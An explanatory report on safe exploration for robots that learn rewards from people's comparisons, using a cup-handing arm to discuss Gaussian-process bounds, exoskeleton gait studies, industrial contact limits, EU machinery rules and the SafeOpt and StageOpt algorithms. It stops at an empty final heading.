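# Safe exploration for robots that learn their reward from people

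## Why is it risky for a robot to learn a reward by trying things on people?

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try behaviours whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of them may damage the robot, the object in its gripper or a person nearby. Safe exploration is the branch of robot learning that tries to limit this harm while still letting the robot gather enough experience to improve. The problem is harder when the robot must also learn from people what good behaviour is, because those people often stand within its reach.

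The example throughout is a robot arm that hands a cup to a person. An engineer can adjust how fast the arm approaches, how stiffly it holds its course when pushed, and how hard the person must pull before the gripper lets go. One handover with one choice of these settings is a *trial*. After two trials, the person gives a *comparison* by saying which handover was better. During each trial, a force sensor in the wrist records the peak contact force, which must stay below a fixed limit, say 25 newtons (about the weight of two and a half litres of water). This limit is a *constraint*, which applies however much the person enjoys the handover. A trial that exceeds it is a *violation*.

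The *reward* is a number for how good the person thinks a handover is. The robot has no access to this number, so it relies on a *reward model*, an estimate that it refits as it receives new comparisons. It needs more trials to improve the estimate. *Exploration* means choosing trials partly for what the robot will learn from them.

### Why people compare instead of writing the reward down

If engineers could write the reward as a formula, the robot could do much of its practice in simulation, without people. For handovers, they mostly can't. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, taught a robot arm to pass a water bottle to people who reached for it at different speeds, and noted that it is unclear which measurable quantities make a handover fluid. The same problem arises with exoskeletons, which are powered frames that walk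 with a person strapped inside. The usual measure is the energy the wearer burns, but Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, found that it did not indicate comfort, because the machine does the walking.

The robot therefore asks people for feedback. Kupcsik and colleagues let people score the robot's handovers from 1 to 10 as well as compare them. A score carries more information, but people find a comparison easier to give, and in these experiments they mostly used scores for handovers that were very good or very bad. Tucker and colleagues did not use scores, citing earlier studies in which comparisons were more reliable.

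A comparison is one bit, and a noisy one. The standard way to turn such bits into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers handover A to handover B when their rewards are r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the model applies the formula in reverse, so if a person prefers A in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting rewards differ by about 1. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. This matters for safety because a person who found both handovers painful can still say which was worse, and that answer looks the same as a choice between two pleasant ones.

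The formula is still in common use. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add up the rewards of the camera images in each of two stretches of robot motion and put the difference between the sums into the formula, although their comparisons come from a vision-language model (an AI system that interprets images and text) instead of a person. But the formula simplifies how people judge outcomes. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that most such methods assume people weigh each possible outcome by its probability, whereas behavioural studies find that people give rare bad events extra weight. In their preliminary experiments on robots that move among pedestrians, where the rare bad event is a collision, a learner that accounted for this extra weight recovered much better rewards from risk-sensitive users. Someone the arm has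 jolted once may well give extra weight to the risk of another jolt when judging later handovers.

### Guessing about handovers that nobody has tried

The robot also needs a prediction for settings it has not tried, with an error bar on the prediction. A Gaussian process supplies both. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, and it starts from an assumption, written into a formula called the kernel, about how quickly the unknown function can change: two almost identical stiffness settings should earn almost identical rewards. Given some data, it returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x, and from these come the confidence bounds:

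μ(x) ± β·σ(x)

A larger β makes the interval more likely to contain the true value. With β = 2, the interval contains the true value at any one setting about 95% of the time, if the model's assumptions hold. σ is small close to past trials and grows with distance from them.

The cup-handing arm can use two of these models, one for peak force and one for the reward. Sensor readings go straight into the force model. The reward model's data are comparisons, which need a formula like Bradley–Terry to connect them to the underlying reward function. The resulting distribution is no longer exactly Gaussian, so Tucker and colleagues approximate it with the Gaussian that fits best around its peak.

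### The trials that teach most

Suppose the arm has made ten gentle handovers and must choose between two settings for the next one (the numbers are invented). A familiar setting has a predicted reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a predicted peak force of 12 newtons with a standard deviation of 1. A much stiffer, faster setting has a predicted reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a predicted peak force of 18 newtons with a standard deviation of 5. A common exploration rule is to try the setting with the highest upper bound on reward. If that bound is two standard deviations above the prediction (β = 2), the bounds are 1.2 and 2.0, so the arm would try the faster setting. The upper bound on that setting's peak force is 28 newtons, above the limit of 25.

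The rule is working as intended. The robot knows least about settings far from everything it has tried, so its estimates of both reward and force have wide error bars there. The uncertainty about reward is a reason to try those settings, even though not knowing the force is a reason to avoid them.

Other ways of choosing trials have the same problem. Wu and colleagues score each possible comparison by its information gain: how uncertain the answer is now, minus how uncertain it would remain if the reward were known. Two handovers that feel alike score almost nothing, since the answer would be close to random whatever the robot learned. The score is high where plausible reward models make confident but conflicting predictions. Wu and colleagues then multiply this score by the predicted chance that the vision-language model will give an answer. Neither factor accounts for contact force. Their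 system also alternates between the learned behaviour and a random one to keep its experience varied. They ran the full procedure on a real two-armed robot, which is reasonable when the robot practises on objects, but a random motion could burn someone if the robot were holding a hot cup a foot from their face.

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning from outcomes alone, without a model of how the world responds, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. In manipulation, such trials can lead to unstable contacts, stress on the hardware, and failures that the robot cannot undo (*OHP-RL*, 2026).

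People may also prefer behaviour that is more dangerous. Kupcsik and colleagues measured much higher contact forces when people were moving than when they stood still, and it was the moving people who strongly preferred faster handovers. The arm settings that people preferred did soften the contact. But a reward model that has so far learned only "faster is better" would lead the robot to try a more dangerous handover next.

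### Keeping people away from the trials

The obvious remedy is to let people judge behaviours that cannot touch them. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people working only at a computer watched pairs of robot videos and supplied 500 comparisons on each of two tasks. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot learned its reward entirely from motions in a simulated kitchen, and only the top-ranked motions then ran on a real arm. This is surely the right choice where it is possible.

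Asking people for their preferences beforehand is less useful when the robot needs to learn how something feels. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked on a robot that washes people in bed, with several parts of its arm resting on the body at once. They observe that stated preferences can differ from comfort under real contact, and that comfort shifts with posture, clothing and fatigue, so the robot has to learn during the washing. But they also call experimenting directly on the user risky, because giving one contact higher priority leaves the controller less freedom to adjust the others. For example, relieving the shoulder can press harder on the stomach.

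One compromise is to take feedback from the person but try out new behavior in simulation. When the user says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers its force threshold for the abdomen, retreats to a safe position, and tries out new priorities on a simulated copy of the scene. It resumes washing once the simulated learning has settled. Most of the exploration then happens without touching the user, but the simulated body has to resemble the real one, and the user still feels some discomfort before making the first complaint.

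### Early work with the person inside the robot

An exoskeleton cannot keep a safe distance from its user, because the user is wearing it. In 2019, Tucker and colleagues introduced an algorithm called CoSpar and tested it on Atalante, an exoskeleton with twelve motorized joints that walks without crutches. CoSpar uses a Gaussian process to model the reward of every available gait. In each round, it draws a random reward function from that model and runs the gait that the function ranks highest. The user says whether they liked it more or less than the previous gait, and CoSpar updates the model. The draws vary widely where the model is uncertain, so an unfamiliar gait sometimes ranks highest, which is how CoSpar explores. Users could also suggest a change, such as a longer step.

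Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials over 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After five trials the model had narrowed the preferred range. At the end, each person walked with the gaits that the model rated best, middling and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits as the model did. This would happen by chance about once in 216 attempts, although telling the best gait from the worst is not a demanding test.

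CoSpar updates its model at every point of a grid, which has a million points with just ten values for each of six settings. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, therefore built LineCoSpar, which restricts each round to a random line through the current best guess, plus the gaits already tried. They also replaced CoSpar's Gaussian curve for the comparisons with the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model, which worked better in practice. Six people who had never worn an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits that varied in six settings. Then, without being told that the test had begun, they compared the predicted best gait with four random ones. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one did so three times out of four, and one only once. The total of 20 out of 24 is good for so few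 trials, but for one of the six people the reward model may have been badly wrong about the gait it ranked best, though four comparisons are too few to be sure.

Neither algorithm contains a constraint, so these people's safety depended on protections outside the learning. Engineers had computed every gait in advance with a procedure that enforces stable walking and physical limits, the settings could vary only within narrow ranges, and in both studies the users decided when to stop walking.

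Later studies also limit the settings a robot can try. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, asked eight people for 12 comparisons each and kept the peak assistance between 5 and 8 newton-metres for comfort, although the motors could deliver 32. In the nearest real counterpart to the cup-handing arm, *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used CoSpar for 20 rounds to tune an arm's stiffness, damping, look-ahead time and release force, each within a preset range. Eight participants then compared the tuned handover with randomly chosen settings from the same ranges, and 29 of 40 answers favoured the tuned one. It is unknown whether the tuned handover would also beat settings chosen by a competent engineer. Because the random settings were tried on people too, every combination within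 the ranges had to be safe.

Limits on the settings a robot can try work if the people who set them already know what is safe, but they can also exclude what users want. In the study by Ramella and colleagues, one timing setting could vary from 10% to 20% of the walking cycle, and the final preferred values averaged 10.9%, close to the lower limit. People may prefer a value below 10%, but the only way to find out is to test settings outside the range that the engineers trusted.

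The risk also depends on what the robot is trying to learn. Tucker (2023), in *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, distinguishes finding the user's favourite gait from mapping the reward across all gaits. An algorithm that searches for the favourite naturally moves away from bad gaits, but one that maps the reward does not, and it will have the user try gaits that feel unsafe. A later algorithm, ROIAL, therefore asks users to label those gaits so that it can avoid them. Tucker also reports sessions with two people with complete motor paraplegia, who took a break every 20 minutes to prevent pressure sores and both rated their final gait "good".

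### Three things that "safe" can mean

Fixed ranges limit what a robot may try, but they don't guarantee that it will avoid excessive force or falls. The methods in the rest of the report aim for explicit guarantees, but what counts as "safe" differs among them. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) sorts constraints by strength into hard ones that always hold, ones that hold with a stated probability, and soft ones that a method only encourages. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also distinguishes constraints that apply at every time step from constraints on the sum or mean of a cost. For the cup-handing arm, it helps to distinguish three guarantees.

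**Every trial is safe with high probability.** If F(x) is the peak force under settings x, the promise is

P(F(x) ≤ 25 N in every trial) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, at least 95 in 100 complete courses of tuning should pass without a single violation. This can be stricter than a guarantee of 99% safety in each separate trial, which would still leave an 18% chance of at least one violation over 20 independent trials. Guarantees that cover every trial usually rest on confidence bounds like those above, so they are only as reliable as the model behind those bounds.

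**The state never leaves a safe region.** The state is the position and speed of everything relevant at one instant, and the guarantee covers every instant, including the middle of a handover. The region might exclude any state in which the gripper is within 20 centimetres of the person's face, or is moving fast close to their hand. To provide this guarantee, a controller slows the arm before the state reaches the region's boundary. Control barrier functions can be used to compute when and how much to slow it. The controller needs the person's position and a model of how the arm responds to commands. Someone also has to translate "no more than 25 newtons" into distances and speeds, because a force limit alone doesn't determine when the arm should start braking.

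**The average accumulated cost stays below a limit.** Here each step has a cost c, and the promise concerns the expected total:

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

If a handover has a cost of 1 when it exceeds 25 newtons and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.02 on the average cost allows 20 violations in a thousand handovers. If the cost is the peak force itself, the limit can protect people even less, because 99 handovers at 5 newtons and one at 100 average just under 6. Some researchers therefore drop the averaging. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the accumulated cost must stay within its limit with probability 1, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires this even during training. The limit still applies to a total, however, so one bad moment can account for a good part of the cost it allows.

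*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose a cost so that a limit on its expected total also limits the probability of any unsafe step. For a handover of 100 control steps with δ = 0.01, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/100, each safe step has a cost of −δ/100, and the expected total must not exceed zero. The δ/100 terms add up to δ over the handover, so the expected number of unsafe steps can be at most 0.01. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is at most one in a hundred per handover.

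A policy that meets the average-cost condition also meets the probability target, but the reverse isn't always true. An arm that presses too hard in one handover out of a hundred, for ten steps each time, meets the probability target exactly. But its expected number of unsafe steps per handover is 0.1, ten times what the average-cost condition allows, so a learner bound by that condition would have to reject this policy.

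## Which safety guarantees do not depend on the reward?

The cup-handing arm has a poor reward model for most of its training, perhaps one based on ten comparisons from someone who wasn't concentrating. A safety guarantee that needed an accurate reward model would be weakest in the early trials, when the robot has the least data. Some guarantees hold however inaccurate the reward model is, and the proof takes four steps.

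### The separation argument

As before, F(x) is the peak contact force under settings x, and its limit is 25 newtons. Before each trial t, the robot uses the wrist sensor's readings to compute an upper confidence bound uₜ(x) on F(x) for every choice of settings x.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds are correct at once: F(x) ≤ uₜ(x) for every setting x and every trial t.
2. Before trial t, the robot collects the settings whose upper bound is within the limit. These form the certified safe set, Sₜ = {x : uₜ(x) ≤ 25 N}.
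3. The robot picks its next setting xₜ from Sₜ, by any rule at all.
4. Whenever the bounds are all correct, F(xₜ) ≤ uₜ(xₜ) ≤ 25 N in every trial. The whole course of trials therefore passes without a violation with probability at least 1 − δ.

None of these steps uses the reward. If a programming error reversed every comparison, the arm would try the handover in the certified safe set that the person hates most, but the force guarantee would not change.

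The argument requires the robot to measure the constraint independently of the reward. Force and reward can still be closely related, since a person may like a handover because it is firm, but no answer from the person, however mistaken, can make a bound on force wrong.

Before the robot has any data, the bounds are so wide that no setting qualifies as safe, so engineers must supply a *safe seed*, a few handovers that they already know to be safe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that uses separate Gaussian processes for the constraints and the reward. The algorithm expands the certified safe set first, then searches within it for the best behaviour. That search can use any standard optimizer, including one that learns from comparisons.

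The same reasoning applies to safety filters, which monitor the arm's state from moment to moment. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that learns how a person moves while it works nearby. One of their controllers steers towards states where the robot's predictions are most uncertain. A filter then replaces each command with the closest one that satisfies a condition on the distance between robot and person. The filter's guarantee is the same whether the original command came from a good reward model, came from a bad one or was chosen at random.

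A limit on average cost is harder to separate from the reward. The robot has to estimate the average for a whole policy (its rule for choosing actions), and each change to the reward model can produce a new policy whose cost the robot has not yet measured.

### What the argument does not promise

The guarantee does not ensure that the final handover will be good. An arm that repeats one gentle handover forever satisfies it, and a wrong reward model can settle on a poor choice inside the certified safe set. Even with a perfect reward model, the robot may be unable to reach the best handover. Sui and colleagues note that the safe region around the best choice may be cut off from the one that contains the seed. For example, the arm might be safe at low and high speeds but vibrate dangerously at medium ones. A robot that starts at low speeds and extends its safe set in small steps would never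 reach the high ones.

The guarantee can also slow learning. It is reliable because its confidence bounds are wide, but wide bounds let the robot certify only a few settings as safe. The robot then needs more trials near the edge of the safe set to enlarge it, and each one uses up some of the person's patience.

The guarantee covers only F. A handover with a peak force of 8 newtons can still tip a cup of hot coffee into someone's lap. To prevent this, an engineer has to anticipate the spill and add another constraint, such as a limit on acceleration, which would be as independent of the reward as the limit on force. A cup 8 centimetres wide and filled to 1 centimetre below the brim starts to spill at a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, or less if the coffee is already sloshing.

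### How the separation breaks

The first step of the proof requires bounds that are correct at every setting and throughout learning. An ordinary error bar is only likely to be correct at any one setting fixed in advance. A bound two standard deviations above the predicted force is too low there about 2.3% of the time, so if the arm has 1,000 possible settings, the true force exceeds the bound at 23 of them on average. The search for reward can lead the arm towards those 23. A person's comparisons contain information about how the arm feels, and therefore about its force, but the force model never uses that information. If the person likes firm handovers, their comparisons may lead the robot to the settings whose force it has underestimated.

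Wider bounds solve this. Over 20 trials, 20,000 bounds must hold, so to keep the total chance of failure at 5%, each can have only a 1 in 400,000 chance of failing. If the model's errors follow its Gaussian distribution, each bound must be about 4.6 standard deviations from the prediction instead of 2. For a handover with a predicted force of 15 newtons and a standard deviation of 3, this raises the upper bound from 21 newtons to about 29, which removes the handover from the certified safe set.

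Counting settings doesn't work when they vary continuously. For that case Sui and colleagues use a width, in standard deviations, of

βₜ = B + R·√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B limits how large and how irregular the unknown function can be, as measured by the kernel, and R is the size of the sensor noise. The quantity γₜ₋₁ is the most information that the earlier trials could have given about the function under any possible placement, so the formula covers trials chosen by any rule, as the third step of the proof requires. With B = 2, R = 1 newton, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05 (all invented), β is about 6.2, and the upper bound in the example rises to about 34 newtons. The engineer still has to supply B, and the guarantee no longer applies if the real force function is rougher than B allows.

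A different problem arises when the same person supplies both the reward and the constraint. Suppose the engineer wants to rule out "rough" handovers, which no sensor on the arm can detect, and asks the person to mark them. A person who is polite or wants to finish the session will mark too few. If that person also tends to prefer the faster of two handovers, the reward model will favour fast settings that the constraint model wrongly classifies as safe. The robot has no other measurement that could expose the error. Bounds computed from people's answers can be valid only if the robot has the right model of how people answer, which is a much bigger assumption than that a force sensor is calibrated.

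In the bed-bathing robot of Madan and colleagues, the complaint that lowers the force threshold for the abdomen also affects the reward, which rises when the robot gives the abdomen higher priority and falls when the force exceeds that threshold. If a user has little feeling in the abdomen and never complains, the threshold would stay at its starting value and the reward would not reflect the problem either. Sui and colleagues suggest that the first stage of a clinical trial could consist only of questions about the patient's comfort. This would separate the questions about safety from those about benefit, although the same patient would still answer both.

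Feedback can also change the settings of the safety layer. If the person keeps preferring faster handovers, a learner with access to the force limit might raise it from 25 newtons to 30, then to 40. Every trial would still pass its check against the current limit. The same thing can happen when comparisons tune a safety filter's settings, such as how close the arm may come before it brakes. In Madan and colleagues' system, users can ask for more force as well as less.

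A simple partial remedy is to let feedback lower the limit but never raise it above the original value. If the original limit is 25 newtons and one person wants no more than 15, every setting certified for 15 is also certified for 25, so the original guarantee still holds. The drawback is that someone who would like 30 newtons cannot have it, because the maximum must stay independent of feedback.

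The last problem is that the proof treats peak force as a property of the arm's settings, when it also depends on how the person moves. After a dozen smooth handovers, someone may begin to reach out earlier and grab harder, and settings that used to give 15 newtons may now give 28. The old readings remain in the force model and keep its error bars narrow around the wrong value. Learning the reward can cause this change. If the arm learns that the person prefers it to move faster, it speeds up and the person reaches faster to keep up, which changes the function that the force bounds are supposed to contain.

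Pandya and Liu observe that much earlier work ignores the robot's influence on the human, and that a robot can stay safe only with respect to its own model of the human. Their filter predicts the person's next position with a Gaussian distribution and leaves a margin of three standard deviations, which gives a 99.7% guarantee at each control step. The guarantee holds if the predicted spread matches the person's real behaviour. They also assume, for simplicity, that the robot knows the person's current position exactly. If failures were independent, at least one would occur in 100 steps near the boundary about 26% of the time, although one failure need not lead to a collision.

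### Contact limits from industrial standards

A limit is independent of the reward only if someone sets it without asking the person in front of the robot which handovers they like. Industry has such limits for *collaborative robots*, which work beside people without a fence. The best-known are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, includes material from that specification. The consultancy IBF Solutions says part 2 of the revision contains its own limits on force and pressure.

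DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains the values that went into the 2016 specification. Some of them matter for a handover:

| Part of the body | Force when trapped (N) | Force in a brief impact (N) | Peak pressure when trapped (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 180–190 |
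| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 |
| Face | 65 | no higher value | 110 |

Engineers designing to the 2025 standard should use the numbers in that document, which may differ. Although there are values for the face, DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with the head through the layout of the workplace, and the eyes and larynx must never be touched.

A robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit, but the wrist sensor measures only force. Although 25 newtons looks very cautious for a hand next to the figures above, it can still exceed the pressure limit. If a chipped handle presses on the back of someone's hand with that force over 0.1 square centimetres, the pressure is 250 newtons per square centimetre, above the limit of about 200. The sensor also misses contact with the arm's elbow, because it registers only loads beyond the wrist.

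The evidence for these limits is mixed. The pressure values come from an experiment in which 100 people reported when pressure turned into pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the subjects would have begun to feel pain at or below it. The force values come from a review of 180 publications and mark the point below which even minor injuries should not occur. The doubling for brief impacts is based on two older papers. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later impact tests that let researchers check the earlier estimates against measurements, and the results go to the standards committees. The limits are reasonable engineering limits for working adults, but they don't guarantee that contact won't hurt.

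The 2017 guide's testing rules also come close to the separation argument. When engineers measure contact forces, they may rely only on limits that the robot enforces as safety functions, through monitoring that meets a set reliability standard. They must switch off any other limit on force or speed, or else assume the worst force, speed and range that the robot can produce. This rule would cover an arm's learned stiffness and approach speed, so the test would assume that the learner might set them to any value.

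Other parts of the guide fit a learning robot less well. It lists a program change among the events that can alter contact forces and call for new measurements, but the cup-handing arm may change its settings after every comparison. Measuring again each time would be impractical, so the engineers could instead measure the worst combination of settings that the safety functions permit and let the arm learn freely within those limits.

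### European rules for machines that learn

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. Under the new regulation's annex of safety requirements, the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

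On a plain reading, the regulation allows the arm to learn a preferred stiffness, and to lower its own force limit if that creates no new danger. The arm may not raise the limit beyond what the risk assessment supports, even if the person asks it to. The person whose comparisons adjust the arm probably counts as an operator, because the regulation's definition includes anyone who adjusts the machine.

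The control system of a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to maintain its safety. If software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year. Safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning must also go through a prescribed assessment procedure. This applies when the learning performs a safety function, as in a trained detector that stops the arm when a face comes near. It doesn't seem to apply to a reward model that works under a fixed force limit, so keeping the reward model separate from the limit may also benefit the manufacturer in practice.

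In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act so that the detailed requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation's annex, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years, and they warn that standards cannot replace protections that the law fails to guarantee. Their concern about uncertainty is fair, although under the same amendment the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products also start only in August 2028. The amendment does not change the rule on the learning phase or the January 2027 date.

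### Harms outside the limits

The industrial limits do not cover many of the people who might want a robot to hand them a cup. The 2017 guide does not deal with household, service or medical robots, and ISO's (2025) summary of part 2 of ISO 10218 appears to exclude places open to the public. A frail patient may bruise at forces that a factory worker barely notices. The table of contact limits also does not account for repeated contacts, so 200 handovers a day at 24 newtons would meet the limits just as one would.

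European law covers more kinds of harm, but it gives few numbers for them. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must prevent burns from hot materials and make sure that nothing the machine holds can fall. They must also reduce operators' discomfort and psychological stress as far as possible. Engineers can turn the first two requirements into limits on acceleration, tilt and grip, which a robot can check with its own sensors. Stress is much harder to measure. An arm that stops abruptly 5 centimetres from someone's hand exerts no force on it but may still frighten them, and the only practical way to find out may be to ask the person who is already supplying the comparisons.

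## How can Bayesian optimization keep trials safe when people only compare them?

Safe exploration from comparisons is easiest when the arm's sensors can measure everything that might hurt the person, so the person only has to say which handovers they prefer. Researchers have a method for this case with a safety proof. It is a form of Bayesian optimization, a family of algorithms for tuning a handful of settings when every trial takes time or wears out hardware.

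Each round of Bayesian optimization fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far, scores every combination of settings the robot could try next, and runs the one with the highest score. One way to score a combination is by its upper bound on reward, the rule that sent the arm towards a fast, stiff handover. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers on tuning real hardware this way, the vast majority of which involved fewer than ten settings. Tens of trials may be enough because the algorithm only adjusts a conventional controller that can already do most of the task, whereas deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

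Standard Bayesian optimization needs a numerical score after each trial. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the winner of a "duel" between two settings. A robot with 1,000 possible settings has 499,500 pairs to compare, so it can't learn about each pair separately. González and colleagues found that their method needed far fewer comparisons than that, mainly because it models correlations, which lets it use the result for one pair to help predict the results for similar pairs. The exoskeleton algorithm CoSpar relies on the same idea, but neither method makes the trials safe.

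### Growing a safe set from one gentle handover

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that adds safety to Bayesian optimization. For a handover, the force margin is the force limit minus the peak force, and a trial is safe if its margin is zero or more.

The engineer has to supply a safe seed and a *Lipschitz constant*, L, which is the fastest rate at which the margin can change as the settings change. From the sensor readings, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound ℓ(x) on the margin of each setting x. If x is already in the certified safe set, the algorithm adds every setting x′ for which

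ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

where d is the distance between the two settings. In words, x′ is safe if the margin at x is large enough to survive the steepest possible fall on the way to x′.

In this example, approach speed is the only setting. The numbers are invented, and the force limit is 50 newtons instead of 25 to allow a large starting margin. The arm is safe at 0.2 metres per second, where its margin is at least 40 newtons. Each extra metre per second reduces the margin by at most 100 newtons. Going 0.4 metres per second faster therefore reduces it by at most 40 newtons, so SafeOpt certifies every speed up to 0.6 metres per second.

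The arm can now try any of these speeds. Suppose it tries 0.5 metres per second. Before the trial, the seed guaranteed a margin of only 10 newtons at that speed. The new readings raise this lower bound to 20 newtons, which is enough for another 0.2 metres per second, so the certified set extends to 0.7. If the readings had left the lower bound at 10 newtons, the certified set would still end at 0.6.

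A person who would like handovers at 0.9 metres per second cannot have them yet, but they are not in danger. Choosing the faster handover in every comparison does not change the lower bound on the margin at any speed. The arm can move at 0.9 metres per second only if sensor readings at lower speeds justify it, for example by showing a margin of at least 20 newtons at 0.7.

SafeOpt chooses each trial from two kinds of setting within the certified set. An *expander* is a certified setting where a good result could certify something new. To check for this, the algorithm assumes the margin equals its upper confidence bound. If the margin at speed 0.5 might be as high as 35 newtons, a trial there could certify speeds up to 0.85, so 0.5 is an expander. A *maximizer* is a certified setting that might still be the best one, because its upper bound on reward is no lower than the highest lower bound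 in the set. SafeOpt tries whichever expander or maximizer has the widest confidence interval.

Expanders matter because the robot may have to try mediocre handovers before it can reach a good one. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler algorithm that always picks the certified setting with the highest upper bound on reward. On artificial problems it sometimes got stuck because it never tried low-reward settings at the edge of the safe set, and SafeOpt did better on average. An ordinary algorithm with no safe set tried a number of unsafe settings.

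### Why the original SafeOpt can't use comparisons

In the 2015 version, the safety constraint is a minimum on the reward itself. This makes sense for film recommendations, one of the paper's applications, where an "unsafe" choice is a film that the user rates below average. It also makes sense for the paper's data on spinal stimulation in rats, where one measurement of muscle activity served as both the reward and the safety signal.

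But no number of comparisons alone can show that a handover's reward is above a fixed minimum, because comparisons only give differences between rewards. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* adds a reference point by using a baseline whose score the learner already knows.

However, the guarantee in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers only the running total. A surplus from earlier rounds can offset a bad one, so the guarantee doesn't protect any one person from a bad round.

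If a robot has a force sensor, measuring safety separately is simpler. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to any number of constraints, each with its own measurements. They point out that a robot can perform well on average and still break a limit, as when an aggressive controller follows its path closely but overshoots. They tested the method on a small quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways. In one experiment, the algorithm tuned two controller settings over 30 flights. The range it searched included settings certain to cause a crash, but none of the flights was unsafe. In another experiment, the algorithm eventually tried an unsafe setting when it ran without the safety constraint.

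This version still requires a numerical reward, and comparisons would interfere with its rule for choosing trials. The rule picks the setting with the widest confidence interval for any of the functions, so it has to compare widths in different units, such as newtons for a safety margin and units of reward. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling them. But *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), which combines comparisons with reports of failed trials, notes that uncertainty about the reward stays high even at settings that people have already compared. The rule could therefore keep choosing trials to learn about the reward when it should be expanding the safe set.

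### StageOpt separates the two jobs

StageOpt, a 2018 algorithm with separate models for the constraints and the reward, avoids this competition by expanding the safe set first and then looking for the best reward. Sui and colleagues designed it partly for cases where the two quantities are unrelated, such as temperature and gripping force.

In **stage one**, the robot ignores the reward when it chooses trials. It tries the expander whose margin is most uncertain, updates the bounds, and recomputes the certified safe set:

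Sₜ = ⋂ᵢ ⋃ₓ {x′ : ℓₜⁱ(x) − Lᵢ·d(x, x′) ≥ hᵢ}, with x ranging over Sₜ₋₁

This is the rule from the speed example, written for several constraints. For each constraint i, the union contains every setting that can be certified from some already certified setting x. The lowest safe value is hᵢ, which is zero for a force margin. The intersection keeps only the settings that pass for every constraint. An arm with limits on both force and tilt would need a large enough margin in each.

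The bounds can only tighten as readings arrive, so a setting that enters the safe set never leaves it. The proof depends on this, but a setting could then stay in the set after it stops being safe, for example if the person starts to grab harder halfway through the session.

Stage one ends when uncertainty about the expanders falls below a chosen tolerance, or when the robot has used up the trials set aside for that stage. In **stage two**, the robot searches the certified set for the setting with the best reward. It can try the setting with the highest upper bound if rewards are numerical, or use any suitable preferential method if people only compare trials.

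Sui and colleagues give a version in which the person compares each trial with the one before, and the Bradley–Terry formula connects the answers to the reward. The safety measurements are still real numbers, which they say is necessary to preserve the guarantee.

On artificial problems, StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found good settings sooner, including when the reward came from comparisons. The tests used 30 random combinations of reward and constraint functions for each type of problem, starting from ten different seeds. Each run had 100 trials, of which stage one could take up to 80. The problems were built to match the algorithms' assumptions, so the results are weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform in real handovers.

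### What the two theorems promise

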